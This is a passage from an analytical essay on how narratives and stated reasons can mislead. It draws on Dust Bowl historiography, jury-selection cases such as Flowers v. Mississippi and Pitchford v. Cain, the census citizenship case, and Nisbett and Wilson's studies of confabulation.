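If the same events can be told as a triumph or a catastrophe, perhaps every historical narrative misleads by giving the past a shape it never had. The philosopher Louis Mink and the historian Hayden White came close to this view. Mink denied that the past is an "untold story" that historians merely write down. White held that no event is tragic in itself, and that a historian makes it tragic by choosing a point of view and a kind of plot. The Dust Bowl fits their case well, because the drought is an obstacle in the middle of Bonnifield's story and the climax of Worster's, and nothing in the weather records for 1935 makes it either one.

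Mink also made a more precise argument in his essay *Narrative Form as a Cognitive Instrument*. Two true histories often don't combine into a longer true one the way two lists of dates do, though they should if histories simply described stretches of the past. Anyone who tried to join Bonnifield's book to Worster's would have to decide whether the farmers who stayed had saved the region or were about to repeat the mistake. Mink inferred that a narrative as a whole makes a claim beyond those of its separate sentences. Study 329 supports him on this point at least, since removing the article's false sentences would have left its conclusion in place.

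In *Interpretation, History, and Narrative* (1990), the philosopher Noël Carroll gave what I think most historians would recognize as the natural reply, that selecting events is different from inventing them. White's argument works only if a true history would have to copy the past in full, and no description of anything does that. Leaving the trees off a road map helps drivers and doesn't make the map fiction. The events in a history are often causally related, and whether one caused another, such as whether ploughing exposed the soil to the wind, doesn't depend on anyone telling a story about it.

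Carroll's reply works better for a plot's causal claims, which a historian can get wrong, than for the words "triumph" and "catastrophe", whose use depends on what the historian and the reader value. Much of the dispute about narrative seems to come from treating these two parts of a plot as one.

The philosopher David Carr (2019) argues that people already live in a story-like way, because someone who acts imagines looking back on the present from a later point. A farmer who broke new sod in 1926 was presumably living out a story about building up a farm, so a historian who tells it that way has not imposed the plot from outside. But Carroll objected, in a review that Cronon cites, that the stories people lived by need not match the ones historians tell. Few farmers can have thought of themselves as characters in the crisis of capitalism. If histories were judged by how well they matched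 the participants' own story, Bonnifield would do better than Worster simply because he admired the farmers, and his admiration can't settle what made the soil blow.

Another worry is that a narrative might be true and still explain nothing. Roth (2017) responds to the objection that narratives have no fixed logical form, which makes it hard to identify what links the explanation to the thing explained, and therefore hard to judge whether the link holds. His answer, developed in Roth (2020), *The Philosophical Structure of Historical Explanation*, draws on what the philosopher Arthur Danto called narrative sentences, which describe an event by referring to something that happened later. An example is "In the 1920s, farmers prepared the way for the Dust Bowl", a fact nobody could have recorded in 1925. Roth argues that when the event to be explained is described in this way, a narrative is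 the proper form for the explanation.

Roth supports Carroll less than he may appear to. He agrees with Mink that there is no single fixed past, and he expects the evaluation of many histories to depend less on fact than on framing. But he also insists that evidence constrains historians. He is probably right about framing when it comes to the lessons of the Dust Bowl, but the facts have turned out to matter a good deal for its causes.

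Velleman (2003), in *Narrative Explanation*, identifies a danger that remains even if both replies succeed. A good story brings its audience to a settled feeling about what happened, such as admiration, grief or anger, which they can mistake for knowledge of how the events came about. Both Dust Bowl books end strongly enough for this to happen. A reader could finish either one with a firm attitude to the farmers and still not know whether heavily ploughed counties were dustier than the rest.

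### Cronon's limits, applied to the two books

Cronon accepts much of what Mink and White say about the power of plot, but he denies that any story will do. He sets three limits. A history must not contradict known facts about the past. It must make ecological sense, so a historian can't say there was dust in the air if there was none. And historians write for communities of critics, who will point out facts they ignored and interpretations they got wrong.

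On the evidence available in 1979, neither book clearly breaks the first limit. Neither breaks the second, since both authors acknowledge the drought and the storms. But the first limit is hard to apply to omissions. One of Cronon's examples of a bad history is an account of steady progress on the Plains that never mentions the Dust Bowl, yet such an account need not contradict any fact. Cronon acknowledges in a footnote that if the plot determines which facts are relevant, testing a story by whether it includes the relevant facts is circular. Readers can avoid this circularity by choosing a question first. Anyone who asks what caused the dust storms needs to know whether there were storms before the ploughs came, whatever plot the historian prefers.

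The historian Geoff Cunfer asked that question, and he is the kind of critic Cronon's third limit relies on. Worster built much of his book around two counties, Cimarron in Oklahoma and Haskell in Kansas, where farmers ploughed a lot of land and severe storms followed. In *Scaling the Dust Bowl*, Cunfer looked at 208 counties, using mapping software unavailable to historians in the 1970s. If ploughing was the main cause, the dust should have been worst where farmers had ploughed most.

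The location of the storms matched the extent of ploughing poorly. Of the 60 counties inside the dust storm region of 1935–1936, 42 still had more than half of their native grass, and 15 still had at least 80%. Haskell County was 71% cropland in 1935, but Harding County in New Mexico, where farmers had ploughed only 9% of the native sod, also had severe and repeated storms. The dust in the little-ploughed counties is unlikely to have come from ploughed fields further east, because the prevailing winds blow from the northwest and those counties were mostly upwind. Drought fitted the location of the storms better, and as the driest area moved during the decade, the dust moved with it. The main exception was the Texas Panhandle in 1935–1936, which was dusty without being especially dry by the region's standards. Farmers there had broken a lot of new sod only five to ten years earlier, so ploughing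 probably did make a difference there.

Cunfer also looked further back, to hundreds of newspaper reports Malin had collected of dust storms in Kansas between 1854 and 1896, when most of the western Plains was still under grass. In 1879 people in one town could not see the buildings across the street, and in 1880 the dust in some houses lay nearly an inch deep. Malin fiercely opposed the New Deal, which gave him a motive to find such reports, but the newspapers had printed them long before the New Deal began.

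Cunfer describes the nineteenth-century storms as just as intense as those of the 1930s, but he accepts that nobody can assess them systematically, because the reports depend on where there were towns and editors. The Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory, a research institute at Columbia University, disagrees, saying that earlier droughts had brought no dust storms like those of the 1930s. It reports that in the worst years of that decade, dust cut visibility to less than a mile on up to a quarter of days. The newspaper evidence has a serious gap here, because clippings can show that storms occurred before the ploughing but not how often visibility fell that low. McLeman and colleagues found general agreement that farming contributed to the erosion and a continuing dispute about how much.

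Both books therefore fall within Cronon's limits. Those limits do weaken Worster's claim that the dust storms were the inevitable result of a culture bent on exploiting the land, since similar droughts seem to have raised dust from land that nobody had farmed. Bonnifield's account of a "mainly natural" disaster holds up better, provided "mainly" allows for places like the Texas Panhandle. His ending is more open to criticism because it celebrates the people who stayed, and judging a disaster by them tends to make it look survivable. As McLeman and colleagues describe, the crisis also bankrupted many local governments and drove large numbers of people off their farms.

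### Experiments that change only the story

Comparing the two books can't establish how much the telling affects what readers believe, because the comparison isn't controlled. Experimenters can test this by holding the evidence fixed and varying the story.

Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie did this with a murder trial in *Explanation-Based Decision Making* (1988). They had 130 students listen to a recorded version of the trial and give a verdict. All the students heard the same evidence, but the researchers varied its order separately for the prosecution and the defence. In "story order" the evidence followed the sequence of events, and in "witness order" it came witness by witness, as in court. The table shows the share of students who found the defendant guilty of murder.

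| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

When only the prosecution used story order, 78% convicted, compared with 31% when only the defence used it. That is a very large effect for a change in order alone. When both sides used the same order, the results were close, at 59% and 63%, which suggests that a side gained an advantage by having the only story that was easy to follow. Real jurors also deliberate and hear lawyers sum up, so the effect in a courtroom could well be smaller.

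A storyteller controls more than the order of events. In *Causal Narratives*, a working paper revised in 2024, Kendall and Charles (2022) varied the causal story that people heard about a set of data. One of their examples is a parent who hears that social media use causes depression. If depression instead makes teenagers use social media more, the two would still be correlated in the data, but a parent who believed the story might impose a ban that did nothing for depression.

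To keep prior opinions out of it, the researchers removed all context. Participants saw small datasets with an action, an outcome and a third variable, each either 0 or 1, and then chose how often to take each action. They earned more for good outcomes. In one dataset, these four rows were equally likely:

| Action | Third variable | Outcome (1 is good) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
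| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The action makes no difference here, because each action leads to a good outcome half the time. Yet true statements about the table can support either choice. What the researchers call a Lever narrative supports action 1 on the grounds that the third variable is 1 only after action 1, and that the outcome is then always good. A Threat narrative treats the action and the third variable as separate influences on the outcome. It can support action 0 on the grounds that when the third variable is 0, only action 0 ever produces a good outcome.

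The theory the researchers tested predicts how far each story should distort beliefs. Someone who accepts the Lever story reasons in two steps. Half the time after action 1, the third variable is 1 and the outcome is certain to be good. The other half of the time, the third variable is 0, and a third of all rows with a 0 there have a good outcome. That gives ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅓ = ⅔ for action 1, and the same reasoning gives only ⅓ for action 0. The second step is wrong because, after action 1, the outcome is never good when the third variable is 0. For someone who accepts the Threat story, the predicted chance of a good outcome falls to ¼ for action 1 and is at least ⅜ for action 0.

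Participants generally moved in the predicted directions, although the Threat story worked much less reliably. Many had already begun to favour the Lever story before they were told it. In another part of the study, participants wrote advice for later participants, who rated how helpful it was. Writers earned more for higher ratings, and nobody had an incentive to mislead. Sound advice was the most common kind, but many people wrote false causal stories, mostly of the Lever type. They seem to have believed these stories, since their own choices were further from the best ones. Readers rated Lever stories as helpful more often than any other kind.

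The effect may be weaker when people know the subject, but stories have advantages that don't show up in a table of 0s and 1s. Kendall and Charles cite work by Graeber and colleagues in which people remembered stories better than statistics, and the stories had more effect on their beliefs. That may help explain why Worster's account of two counties is so much better known than Cunfer's study of 208.

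### Telling the story the other way

These experiments suggest a way to test a story without new evidence, which is to retell its facts so that they lead to the opposite conclusion. Like the original, the retelling must make no false statements and leave out no relevant facts. If it is about as convincing as the original, the facts they share do not support either conclusion very strongly. The next step is to look for a fact on which the two versions disagree. For the Dust Bowl, that fact was how much dust blew from land that farmers had left alone.

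Hearing both versions seems to help. When Kendall and Charles gave participants two conflicting stories, the participants chose something in between. In the dataset above, this brought them closer to the right answer, but only because that answer lay between the two. Participants also chose something in between when the researchers paired a misleading story with a plain summary of the true relationship and a recommendation of the best choice, and this compromise left them partly wrong. An opposing story is a useful prompt to look for evidence, but settling on a midpoint between two stories is a poor way to find the truth.

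A successful retelling does not prove that the original misleads, since someone can usually write another history from what the first one omits. Whether the omissions mislead depends on the question people use the story to answer. Bonnifield's attention to those who stayed is useful for learning how they coped, but it is a poor guide to whether the region as a whole came through well. Neither book is much use to someone asking what happened to the Pawnees.

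An author can't always escape criticism by claiming afterwards to have been answering a narrower question. Worster summed up his argument about the Plains with the words "That is how and why the Dust Bowl came about", and to explain that, he also needed to tell readers about Harding County. His choice of evidence would be hard to fault if he had set out only to describe farming in Cimarron and Haskell counties.

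## A prosecutor's reasons for removing jurors

Cunfer could check a story about two counties against records from 208 counties, but a judge has less to work with when a lawyer removes someone from a jury. The lawyer usually gives no reason and, if the judge asks for one, offers a sentence or two about a near-stranger. American courts have spent 40 years working out how to tell whether such a reason is real or a pretext. Their most useful method is to compare the person removed with similar people the lawyer kept, much as Ruth could have compared the late packers with the punctual ones.

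### The three steps of *Batson v. Kentucky*

At the start of an American criminal trial, the judge and the lawyers question a pool of potential jurors. The judge can remove anyone who has a conflict of interest or cannot be impartial. Each side can then remove a fixed number of others with *peremptory strikes*, which traditionally need no explanation.

For a long time prosecutors could use these strikes to keep Black people off juries. In *Swain v. Alabama* (1965), the Supreme Court let a prosecutor strike people because of their race in an individual case, unless the defendant could show that the state had excluded Black jurors in case after case. Almost nobody could. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the Court held that the Constitution forbids even one strike based on race, and it created a procedure for detecting such strikes. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Pitchford v. Cain* (2026) restates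 the three steps:

1. The defendant makes an initial showing that the prosecutor struck someone because of race, often by pointing to the number of Black people struck.
2. The prosecutor must give a race-neutral reason for the strike.
3. The defence can argue that this reason is a pretext, and the judge decides whether it is, considering all the relevant evidence.

The judge decides whether discriminatory intent motivated the strike "in substantial part", and does not have to find that race was the only actual reason.

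*Batson* also ruled out a reason that some prosecutors would honestly have given: that a Black juror would probably favour a Black defendant. So a prosecutor who acts on that assumption has a strong incentive to give a different reason. Honest and dishonest prosecutors will both offer neutral reasons at step two, and the court can only tell them apart at step three.

The Court has said that the best evidence at this point is often the lawyer's demeanour. The land-sale experiment gives some reason to doubt this, since sellers trusted people who misled them with true statements about as much as they trusted people who were honest. Trial judges have more practice at reading demeanour than the students in the experiment, and they often know the lawyers. But appeal judges have only a transcript, so they need a test they can apply to it.

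### Six trials in a small town

The most detailed example of such a test is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019). In 1996 someone murdered four people at a furniture store in Winona, Mississippi, a town of about 5,000. The state charged Curtis Flowers, a Black man the store had recently fired. The same white prosecutor tried him six times.

| Trial | Black people eligible for the jury | Strikes the prosecutor used on Black people | Jury | Result |
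|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 (of 12 strikes) | All white | Conviction, reversed for misconduct |
| 2 | 5 | 5 (judge disallowed one) | 11 white, 1 Black | Conviction, reversed for misconduct |
| 3 | 16 | 15 (of 15) | 11 white, 1 Black | Conviction, reversed for discrimination in jury selection |
| 4 | 16 | 11 (of 11) | 7 white, 5 Black | No verdict |
| 5 | No record | No record | 9 white, 3 Black | No verdict |
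| 6 | 6 | 5 (of 6) | 11 white, 1 Black | Conviction, appealed to the Supreme Court |

In the five trials with records, the prosecutor could have struck 42 Black prospective jurors and struck 41. Every jury with at most one Black member convicted Flowers, and the two juries with more than one failed to reach a verdict. Six trials are too few to establish much about how juries behave, but a prosecutor who looked at these results would have had an obvious tactical motive to remove Black jurors.

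Chance is a poor explanation for the strikes. Before the sixth trial, the final pool had 26 people, 6 of them Black. If the prosecutor had chosen his six strikes at random, the probability of striking at least five Black people would have been (6 × 20 + 1) / 230,230, or about 1 in 1,900.

Prosecutors don't strike jurors at random, though, as Justice Clarence Thomas pointed out in his dissent. Flowers's family was prominent among Winona's Black residents. The trial court called 600 people to find enough jurors, and the pool went from 42% to 28% Black before either side had used a strike, which the trial judge attributed to the family's prominence. A prosecutor who ignored race and struck everyone close to the family would still have struck mostly Black people, and the 1-in-1,900 figure doesn't rule out that explanation.

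It explains the earlier trials less well. At the second trial, one of the prosecutor's reasons was that a Black juror had been nodding off, and the judge found that this was false. After the third, the lead opinion in the Mississippi Supreme Court called the initial evidence of discrimination as strong as any the court had seen. Thomas still counted 49 of the 50 strikes in the earlier trials as race-neutral, which is hard to reconcile with the state judges' conclusions.

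The prosecutor's questions at the sixth trial also differed by race. He and his colleagues asked the five Black people they struck 145 questions, or 29 each, and asked the 11 white people who ended up on the jury 12 questions, or about one each. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who wrote for the seven justices in the majority, explained that this disparity can make a pretext harder to detect. Long questioning of Black jurors will usually turn up something that a prosecutor can later cite as a reason. If the prosecutor doesn't ask white jurors the same things, the transcript will contain no answers from them to compare.

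Thomas replied that lawyers naturally ask more questions of people they have doubts about. Flowers's own lawyers asked an average of about 40 questions of each person they struck, all of them white. He also noted that the prosecution asked only five questions of Carolyn Wright, the one juror whose removal the Court held to be discriminatory. Both are good objections to using the totals, but they do less to explain contrasts between individual jurors. Dianne Copper, who was Black, was asked 18 follow-up questions about her ties to Flowers's family and to witnesses. Pamela Chesteen, who was white and also knew several members of the family, was asked no follow-up questions individually, although the prosecution had asked her about the family during group questioning.

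### The strike of Carolyn Wright

Wright seemed in some ways like a juror a prosecutor would want. She strongly supported the death penalty and had a relative who was a prison guard. The prosecutor said he struck her because she knew several defence witnesses, had worked at the same Wal-Mart as Flowers's father, had worked with one of Flowers's sisters, and had lost a debt case brought by Tardy Furniture, the store where the murders took place.

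One of these reasons was false. Wright had not worked with the sister, and the trial judge said so immediately. The other reasons were true of Wright, so the justices had to ask whether they were also true of people the prosecutor had accepted. The table combines the majority's comparison with the facts Thomas added.

| | Wright (Black) | Chesteen (white) | Waller (white) | Lester (white) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
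| People she or he knew in the case | 34 | 31 | 18 | 27 |
| Defence witnesses among them | 19 | 14 | About 6 | About 6 |
| Tie to Flowers's family | Had worked at the father's Wal-Mart | Served family members at a bank | None mentioned | Met family members at the same bank |
| Tie to the victims | The store had sued her | Friend of the owner's daughter | Served on the school board with a victim | Related to the owner by marriage |
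| Prosecutor's decision | Strike | Accept | Accept | Accept |

The prosecutor accepted Chesteen, so knowing people in the case, or even many defence witnesses, wasn't enough by itself to make him strike someone. He also didn't seem very curious about these connections, since he asked none of the three white jurors individual follow-up questions about their ties to witnesses. He did not ask Wright how well she knew Flowers's father either, and nothing in the record suggested that the two had worked together or been close.

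The lawsuit is different because only Wright and another Black woman, Edith Burnside, said yes when the prosecution asked everyone in the pool whether Tardy Furniture had ever sued them. The prosecutor struck both, so we can't tell whether he would have struck a white juror who had been sued. Kavanaugh pointed out that the debt was 13 years old and that Wright had paid it. Thomas answered that the murdered owner's daughter was among those who had sued Wright and was also a witness at the trial. I think most lawyers would side with Thomas on this reason.

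He also made a good comparison with Alexander Robinson, a Black man whom the prosecutor accepted and who was a customer at a store where Flowers's brother worked. The trial judge concluded that the prosecution had struck people who had worked with the Flowers family and kept people who had only dealt with them as customers or bank staff. That rule would explain why the prosecution kept Robinson, Chesteen and Lester but struck Wright. Kavanaugh suggested that a prosecutor may accept one Black juror to disguise a pattern of strikes. This does happen, but an argument that treats both striking and keeping Black jurors as signs of discrimination needs a lot of other evidence.

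The false statements are also weaker evidence than they first appear. Besides the mistake about Wright, the majority found errors in the prosecutor's statements about three other Black jurors, including a claim that one was Flowers's aunt. Thomas answered that the lawyers were relying on handwritten notes about 156 people, and that the woman was related to Flowers by marriage. Also, the judge had asked for reasons only for the strikes of Black jurors, so any mistakes in those reasons had to be about Black jurors.

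The dissent has a decent case on the Wright strike alone, and Kavanaugh accepted that the strike might have been permissible "in a different context." But the 41 strikes and the state courts' earlier findings make it much harder to believe that race played no substantial part. The Court reversed the conviction without deciding whether Flowers was guilty, and Mississippi dropped the charges in 2020.

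### Why the comparison needs no access to the prosecutor's mind

The U.S. Supreme Court had set out much of this method in an earlier Texas case, *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005). According to the edited opinion from Oxford University Press, the jury pool of 108 included 20 Black people, nine of whom were excused for cause or by agreement. Prosecutors struck 10 of the remaining 11, or 91%. Justice David Souter called that disparity remarkable but found side-by-side comparisons of individual jurors more powerful.

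A comparison of this kind, usually called comparative juror analysis, goes roughly as follows:

1. List the reasons the prosecutor gave at the time. In *Miller-El* the Court held that a prosecutor must "stand or fall on the plausibility of the reasons he gives", so lawyers can't rescue a strike years later by thinking of a better reason.
2. Check in the transcript whether each reason is true of the person struck.
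3. Look for people of another race whom the prosecutor accepted even though the reason applied equally to them.
4. Check whether the prosecutor asked about the subject. Someone who claims to worry about a juror's ties to witnesses, but asks nobody about them, probably wasn't very worried.
5. Look for other differences between the jurors that could explain why the prosecutor treated them differently.

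We would like to know whether the prosecutor would have struck Wright if she had been white, but nobody can rerun jury selection to find out. We can instead look at the record of what he decided about Chesteen, who is white and an imperfect substitute for a white Wright. This comparison doesn't require a theory of how he thinks. He said he struck Wright because she knew defence witnesses, which implies something about how he would treat other people who knew defence witnesses. A judge can check that with a transcript and a list of who was on the jury.

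A mismatch shows only that the stated reason was not enough by itself to produce the strike, not what else contributed. The prosecutor might have disliked Wright, or have paid less attention to white jurors because he was in a hurry. To conclude that race accounted for the strike, the justices needed the pattern across jurors and trials. In *Miller-El*, the judges also had a jury selection manual that emphasized race, according to *U.S. Supreme Court*, the Death Penalty Information Center's summary of the ruling.

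### When the comparison goes wrong

Lawyers weigh several things at once, so a reason can affect a decision without being enough to decide it alone. Suppose a prosecutor who ignores race gives each juror one point for knowing many defence witnesses, one for a connection to the defendant's family and one for having been in a dispute with the victim's family. He subtracts a point for friendship with the victim's family and strikes anyone who scores two or more. He strikes Wright, who scores three, and keeps Chesteen, who scores one. Chesteen is white, knows many defence witnesses and has a connection to the defendant's family, so anyone who checked the prosecutor's reasons one at a time might call those two reasons pretexts, even though both contributed to Wright's score.

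Requiring an exact match would avoid this error but make the test useless, since no two jurors are identical. A prosecutor could also defeat the test by adding reasons until no other juror fitted all of them. *Miller-El* therefore requires only that the jurors be similar, which leaves judges to decide which differences matter. Judges should probably be more cautious about accepting an explanation that lists many reasons, since each added reason makes the explanation harder to test.

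Discrimination is easier to detect over many strikes, because a prosecutor's combination of reasons has to come out against Black jurors each time. But most trials supply only a few strikes. Justice Samuel Alito joined the majority in *Flowers* only because of the case's unusual history. He wrote that if a different prosecutor in a larger place had given any of these reasons, and the trial judge had believed it, an appeal court would probably have had little difficulty upholding the strike. Flowers could show a pattern partly because the state had tried him so many times. A defendant with one trial and two suspicious strikes has far less evidence, even if race played just as large a part.

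The test can also fail if the stated reason is closely tied to race. The ACLU of Mississippi, a civil liberties group supporting death row prisoner Willie Manning, says that prosecutors at his 1994 trial struck six of nine Black prospective jurors for reasons that included reading *Ebony* or *Jet*, magazines aimed at Black readers. The prosecutors may well have kept no white person who read *Jet*, because there may have been none to keep. Comparison works best on reasons that apply to people of both races.

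Finally, a prosecutor can be sincere and still biased. He might take a Black juror's crossed arms as hostility and a white juror's as a sign that the room is cold, and then truthfully report that he struck the one who seemed hostile. The test under *Batson* is whether he intended to discriminate, so a judge who believes him is likely to allow the strike. Even a judge who doubts him may hesitate to find that a lawyer lied about race. Justice Stephen Breyer argued in *Miller-El* that the Court should end peremptory strikes, The New York Times reported. He wrote that lawyers' use of racial and gender stereotypes in choosing juries seemed more systematic than ever.

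### When a judge stops at the second step

The Court returned to the subject in *Pitchford v. Cain* on 28 May 2026. A Mississippi jury had sentenced Terry Pitchford to death for his part in a robbery in which his accomplice killed a shopkeeper. The prosecutor, Doug Evans, had also prosecuted Flowers, and the judge had presided over the last two Flowers trials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules for Black death row inmate from Mississippi* (2026).

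By the time the lawyers used their strikes, the pool had 36 white and 5 Black people. Evans struck four of the Black people and three of the white people, or 80% and 8%. The Spokesman-Review's *Supreme Court sides with Mississippi man on death row* (2026) also reports that he had written "W" or "B" beside the names on his list. He gave these reasons for the four strikes:

- One person had come back from lunch 15 minutes late and had a history of mental problems.
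- Two had brothers with convictions for violent offences.
- One had no opinion on the death penalty and was, like Pitchford, a young unmarried father.

The trial judge declared each reason race-neutral but never decided whether any of them was the actual reason. When the defence raised the issue again at the end of jury selection, he said the objection was already clear in the record. The Mississippi Supreme Court later held that Pitchford had given up the argument about pretext by not making it at trial.

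The Court held, by five votes to four, that this was unreasonable. Kavanaugh, again writing for the majority, noted that comparing the struck jurors with similar white jurors is often the only way to prove pretext at step three, and that the trial judge had cut off the defence before it could try. Justice Neil Gorsuch disagreed about what had happened. He thought the transcript showed that the lawyers had repeated a statistical argument and never mentioned comparing individual jurors. One of them later said that she had failed to challenge the reasons as pretextual. Gorsuch also stressed that federal courts can overturn a state conviction only if the state court's decision was unreasonable, and he thought this one wasn't. The lawyer's statement is awkward for the majority, but the judge still never ruled on pretext.

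The justices did not compare the jurors themselves or decide whether Evans's reasons were genuine, and they sent Pitchford's case back to the lower courts. Some news reports overstated the ruling by treating it as throwing out his conviction. Raw Story's *Justice Sonia Sotomayor blasts Mississippi's Supreme Court over racial bias* (2026) reports that a few days after the ruling, Sotomayor criticised the Mississippi Supreme Court again, this time over the standard it had used in the case of Tony Terrell Clark, another Black man on death row.

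### State rules that drop the search for intent

Some states no longer ask judges to identify the lawyer's actual reason for a strike. Under General Rule 37, which Washington State adopted in 2018, a judge must refuse a peremptory strike if an objective observer *could* view race or ethnicity as a factor in it. The rule defines this observer as someone who knows that unconscious as well as deliberate bias has kept people off juries. The judge doesn't have to find that the lawyer intended to discriminate. A similar California statute, in force for criminal trials since 2022, requires a substantial likelihood that an objectively reasonable person *would* view race or another protected characteristic as a factor.

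Both states also presume that certain common reasons are invalid because lawyers have often used them to exclude minorities. These reasons include having a close relationship with someone who has a criminal conviction, living in a high-crime neighbourhood and having a child outside marriage. If Pitchford's trial had taken place in Washington, that presumption would have applied to at least part of Evans's explanation for three of his four strikes of Black jurors.

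These rules deal better with the sincere but biased prosecutor, and they let a judge refuse a strike without calling anyone a liar. They will also sometimes block a strike that had nothing to do with race. That seems tolerable, since the lawyer loses one optional strike and can still ask the judge to remove someone who is unfit. But a judge who applies these rules learns less about why the lawyer acted. Someone who wants to know whether Evans told the truth about his reasons would still need to compare the jurors.

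### The census question and the order of events

Comparison requires several similar decisions, but sometimes there is only one. In 2018 Wilbur Ross, the U.S. Secretary of Commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask everyone about citizenship. He said that the Justice Department had requested the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Opponents feared that the question would deter immigrants from responding and cause an undercount. They sued, and the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019).

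The justices looked at the order of events, because there was no second census question to compare with this one. If the Justice Department's request had prompted the decision, the request should have come first. According to Justia's summary of *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Ross began trying to reinstate the question a week after taking office, with no sign of interest in the Voting Rights Act. His staff then tried to get other agencies to ask for citizenship data before they settled on the voting-rights rationale. The Justice Department did make the request, but Ross's department had sought it.

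Chief Justice John Roberts concluded that the evidence "tells a story that does not match the explanation the Secretary gave" (reprinted in LexisNexis, *Ross' Rationale for Census Citizenship Question 'Contrived'*, 2019). He accepted that officials often have unstated reasons as well as stated ones, but objected that the only reason Ross had stated seemed contrived. Four other justices joined this part of his opinion, and the Court sent the decision back to Ross's department.

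This test can mislead when someone favours a policy early on, finds a better reason for it later and then acts on the better reason. Dates can show that a reason did not start the process, but they are weaker evidence about what kept it going. (Jones's concert-goer is the reverse case, since the posters started the belief and longing may have sustained it.) The evidence against Ross was stronger than a date alone, because his staff had been asking agencies to supply the reason.

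### Whether an adequate reason should be enough

Roberts held that the Constitution and the Census Act both allowed the question. In the words of the law firm Gibson Dunn (2019), the stated rationale was "reasonable and reasonably explained" and still contrived. The four dissenters on this point thought its reasonableness should have settled the matter. Thomas, joined by Gorsuch and Kavanaugh, argued that the question had a legal and evidentiary basis and that the Court should not have assumed Ross was misrepresenting his views, according to Jackson & Campbell's *Court Blocks The Citizenship Question From The 2020 Census Questionnaire For Now* (2019). Alito wrote that judges had no authority to ask whether Ross's stated reasons were "his only reasons or his real reasons", as quoted in WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt* (2019).

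There is a serious argument for this, because a policy can be good whatever its author was thinking, like the sugary-drinks tax whose backers owned stock in a low-sugar firm. Almost every political decision also has motives left out of the official record, and opponents with enough documents can usually find some. Thomas pointed out that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action as pretextual, and Independent Women's Forum's *The Supreme Court's Fractured Decision on the Citizenship Question* (2019) repeats the point with approval. Ballotpedia's *Department of Commerce v. New York* describes the dissenters' further warning that the ruling would give challengers a new way to attack government decisions. The question put to the Court, which the Federalist Society reproduces, suggested a narrower rule, under which judges would look behind an adequate reason only if there was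 evidence that the official disbelieved it, had irreversibly prejudged the issue or had acted on a legally forbidden basis.

In a passage quoted by the Sun Journal, Roberts answered that agencies must give "genuine justifications for important decisions" so that courts and the public can scrutinize them. If any adequate reason will do, an agency can pick whichever one is easiest to defend, and everyone else will examine a reason that had no influence on the decision instead of the one that did. I find this persuasive when the stated reason played no part in the decision, as Roberts thought was true here, but much less so when it was one of several real motives.

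The dissenters could accept all of *Batson* without contradiction. Kavanaugh had written the *Flowers* opinion six days before he joined Thomas's dissent in the census case. Under *Batson*, finding that a prosecutor's stated reason is a pretext helps to prove a separate wrong, because acting on race is itself unconstitutional. Roberts never identified a forbidden motive behind the citizenship question. The majority treated the contrived explanation as a defect by itself, and the remedy was correspondingly mild. Ross's department could try again with a better explanation, but the 2020 census went ahead without the question.

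## People's explanations of their own choices

Confabulation is harder to expose than pretext because someone who sincerely believes the wrong reason may leave no memo or email that reveals the mistake. Psychologists have still detected it, usually by setting up the choice themselves so that they knew something about its causes that the person choosing did not.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

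The most famous example comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), which reviews earlier research and adds some small new studies. In one study, interviewers posing as consumer researchers asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason. When asked directly whether position could have had an effect, nearly everyone said no, and most looked worried by the question.

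The psychologists found the effect by accident, after failing to influence shoppers with the smell of the garments. They guessed that people looked along the table from left to right and, as shoppers often do, waited to choose until they had seen most of the garments.

In "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson concluded that people who explain a choice usually judge what would be a plausible cause rather than remember how they made it. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there has probably asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that his worst enemies weren't there. His answer may well be right, but a stranger could have given it too.

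If this is how people explain themselves, they should miss causes that seem implausible and report plausible ones that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson found both errors. In one study, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later named a detergent. Pairs like this raised the average frequency of the intended answers (here, Tide) from 10% to 20%, but students explained their answers by saying, for example, that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. In another study, students read a harrowing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact.

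Their most direct evidence that people were guessing came from comparing them with outsiders. Nisbett and his colleague Bellows had women read a file on someone applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. They varied five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had spilled coffee during her interview and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers then rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each fact had affected each rating. Other people, who hadn't seen the file, guessed the effects from one-line descriptions of the facts. The table shows how closely the readers' reports correlated with the real effects and with the outsiders' guesses (1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none).

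| Rating of the applicant | Readers' reports and real effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much the reader liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers were accurate only about intelligence, where everyone knows what ought to count, and outsiders were just as accurate. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a correct report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

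### Problems with the early studies

The correlations in the table are imprecise because each compares averages for just five facts. By the usual formula, a correlation of 0.14 over five points is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.91. Critics soon complained about the statistics, and a reanalysis of the job-applicant study found evidence that readers had some access to what had influenced them.

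Averages also can't show which individuals were wrong. If word pairs raised the frequency of an answer from 10% to 20%, about half of the people who gave that answer would have given it anyway. A student who said "Tide" because his mother used it may simply have been right. Nisbett and Wilson admitted as much, and also that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They had deliberately chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results can't show how often people are wrong in general. (Their own predictions about what would influence people turned out to be no better than the participants' reports.)

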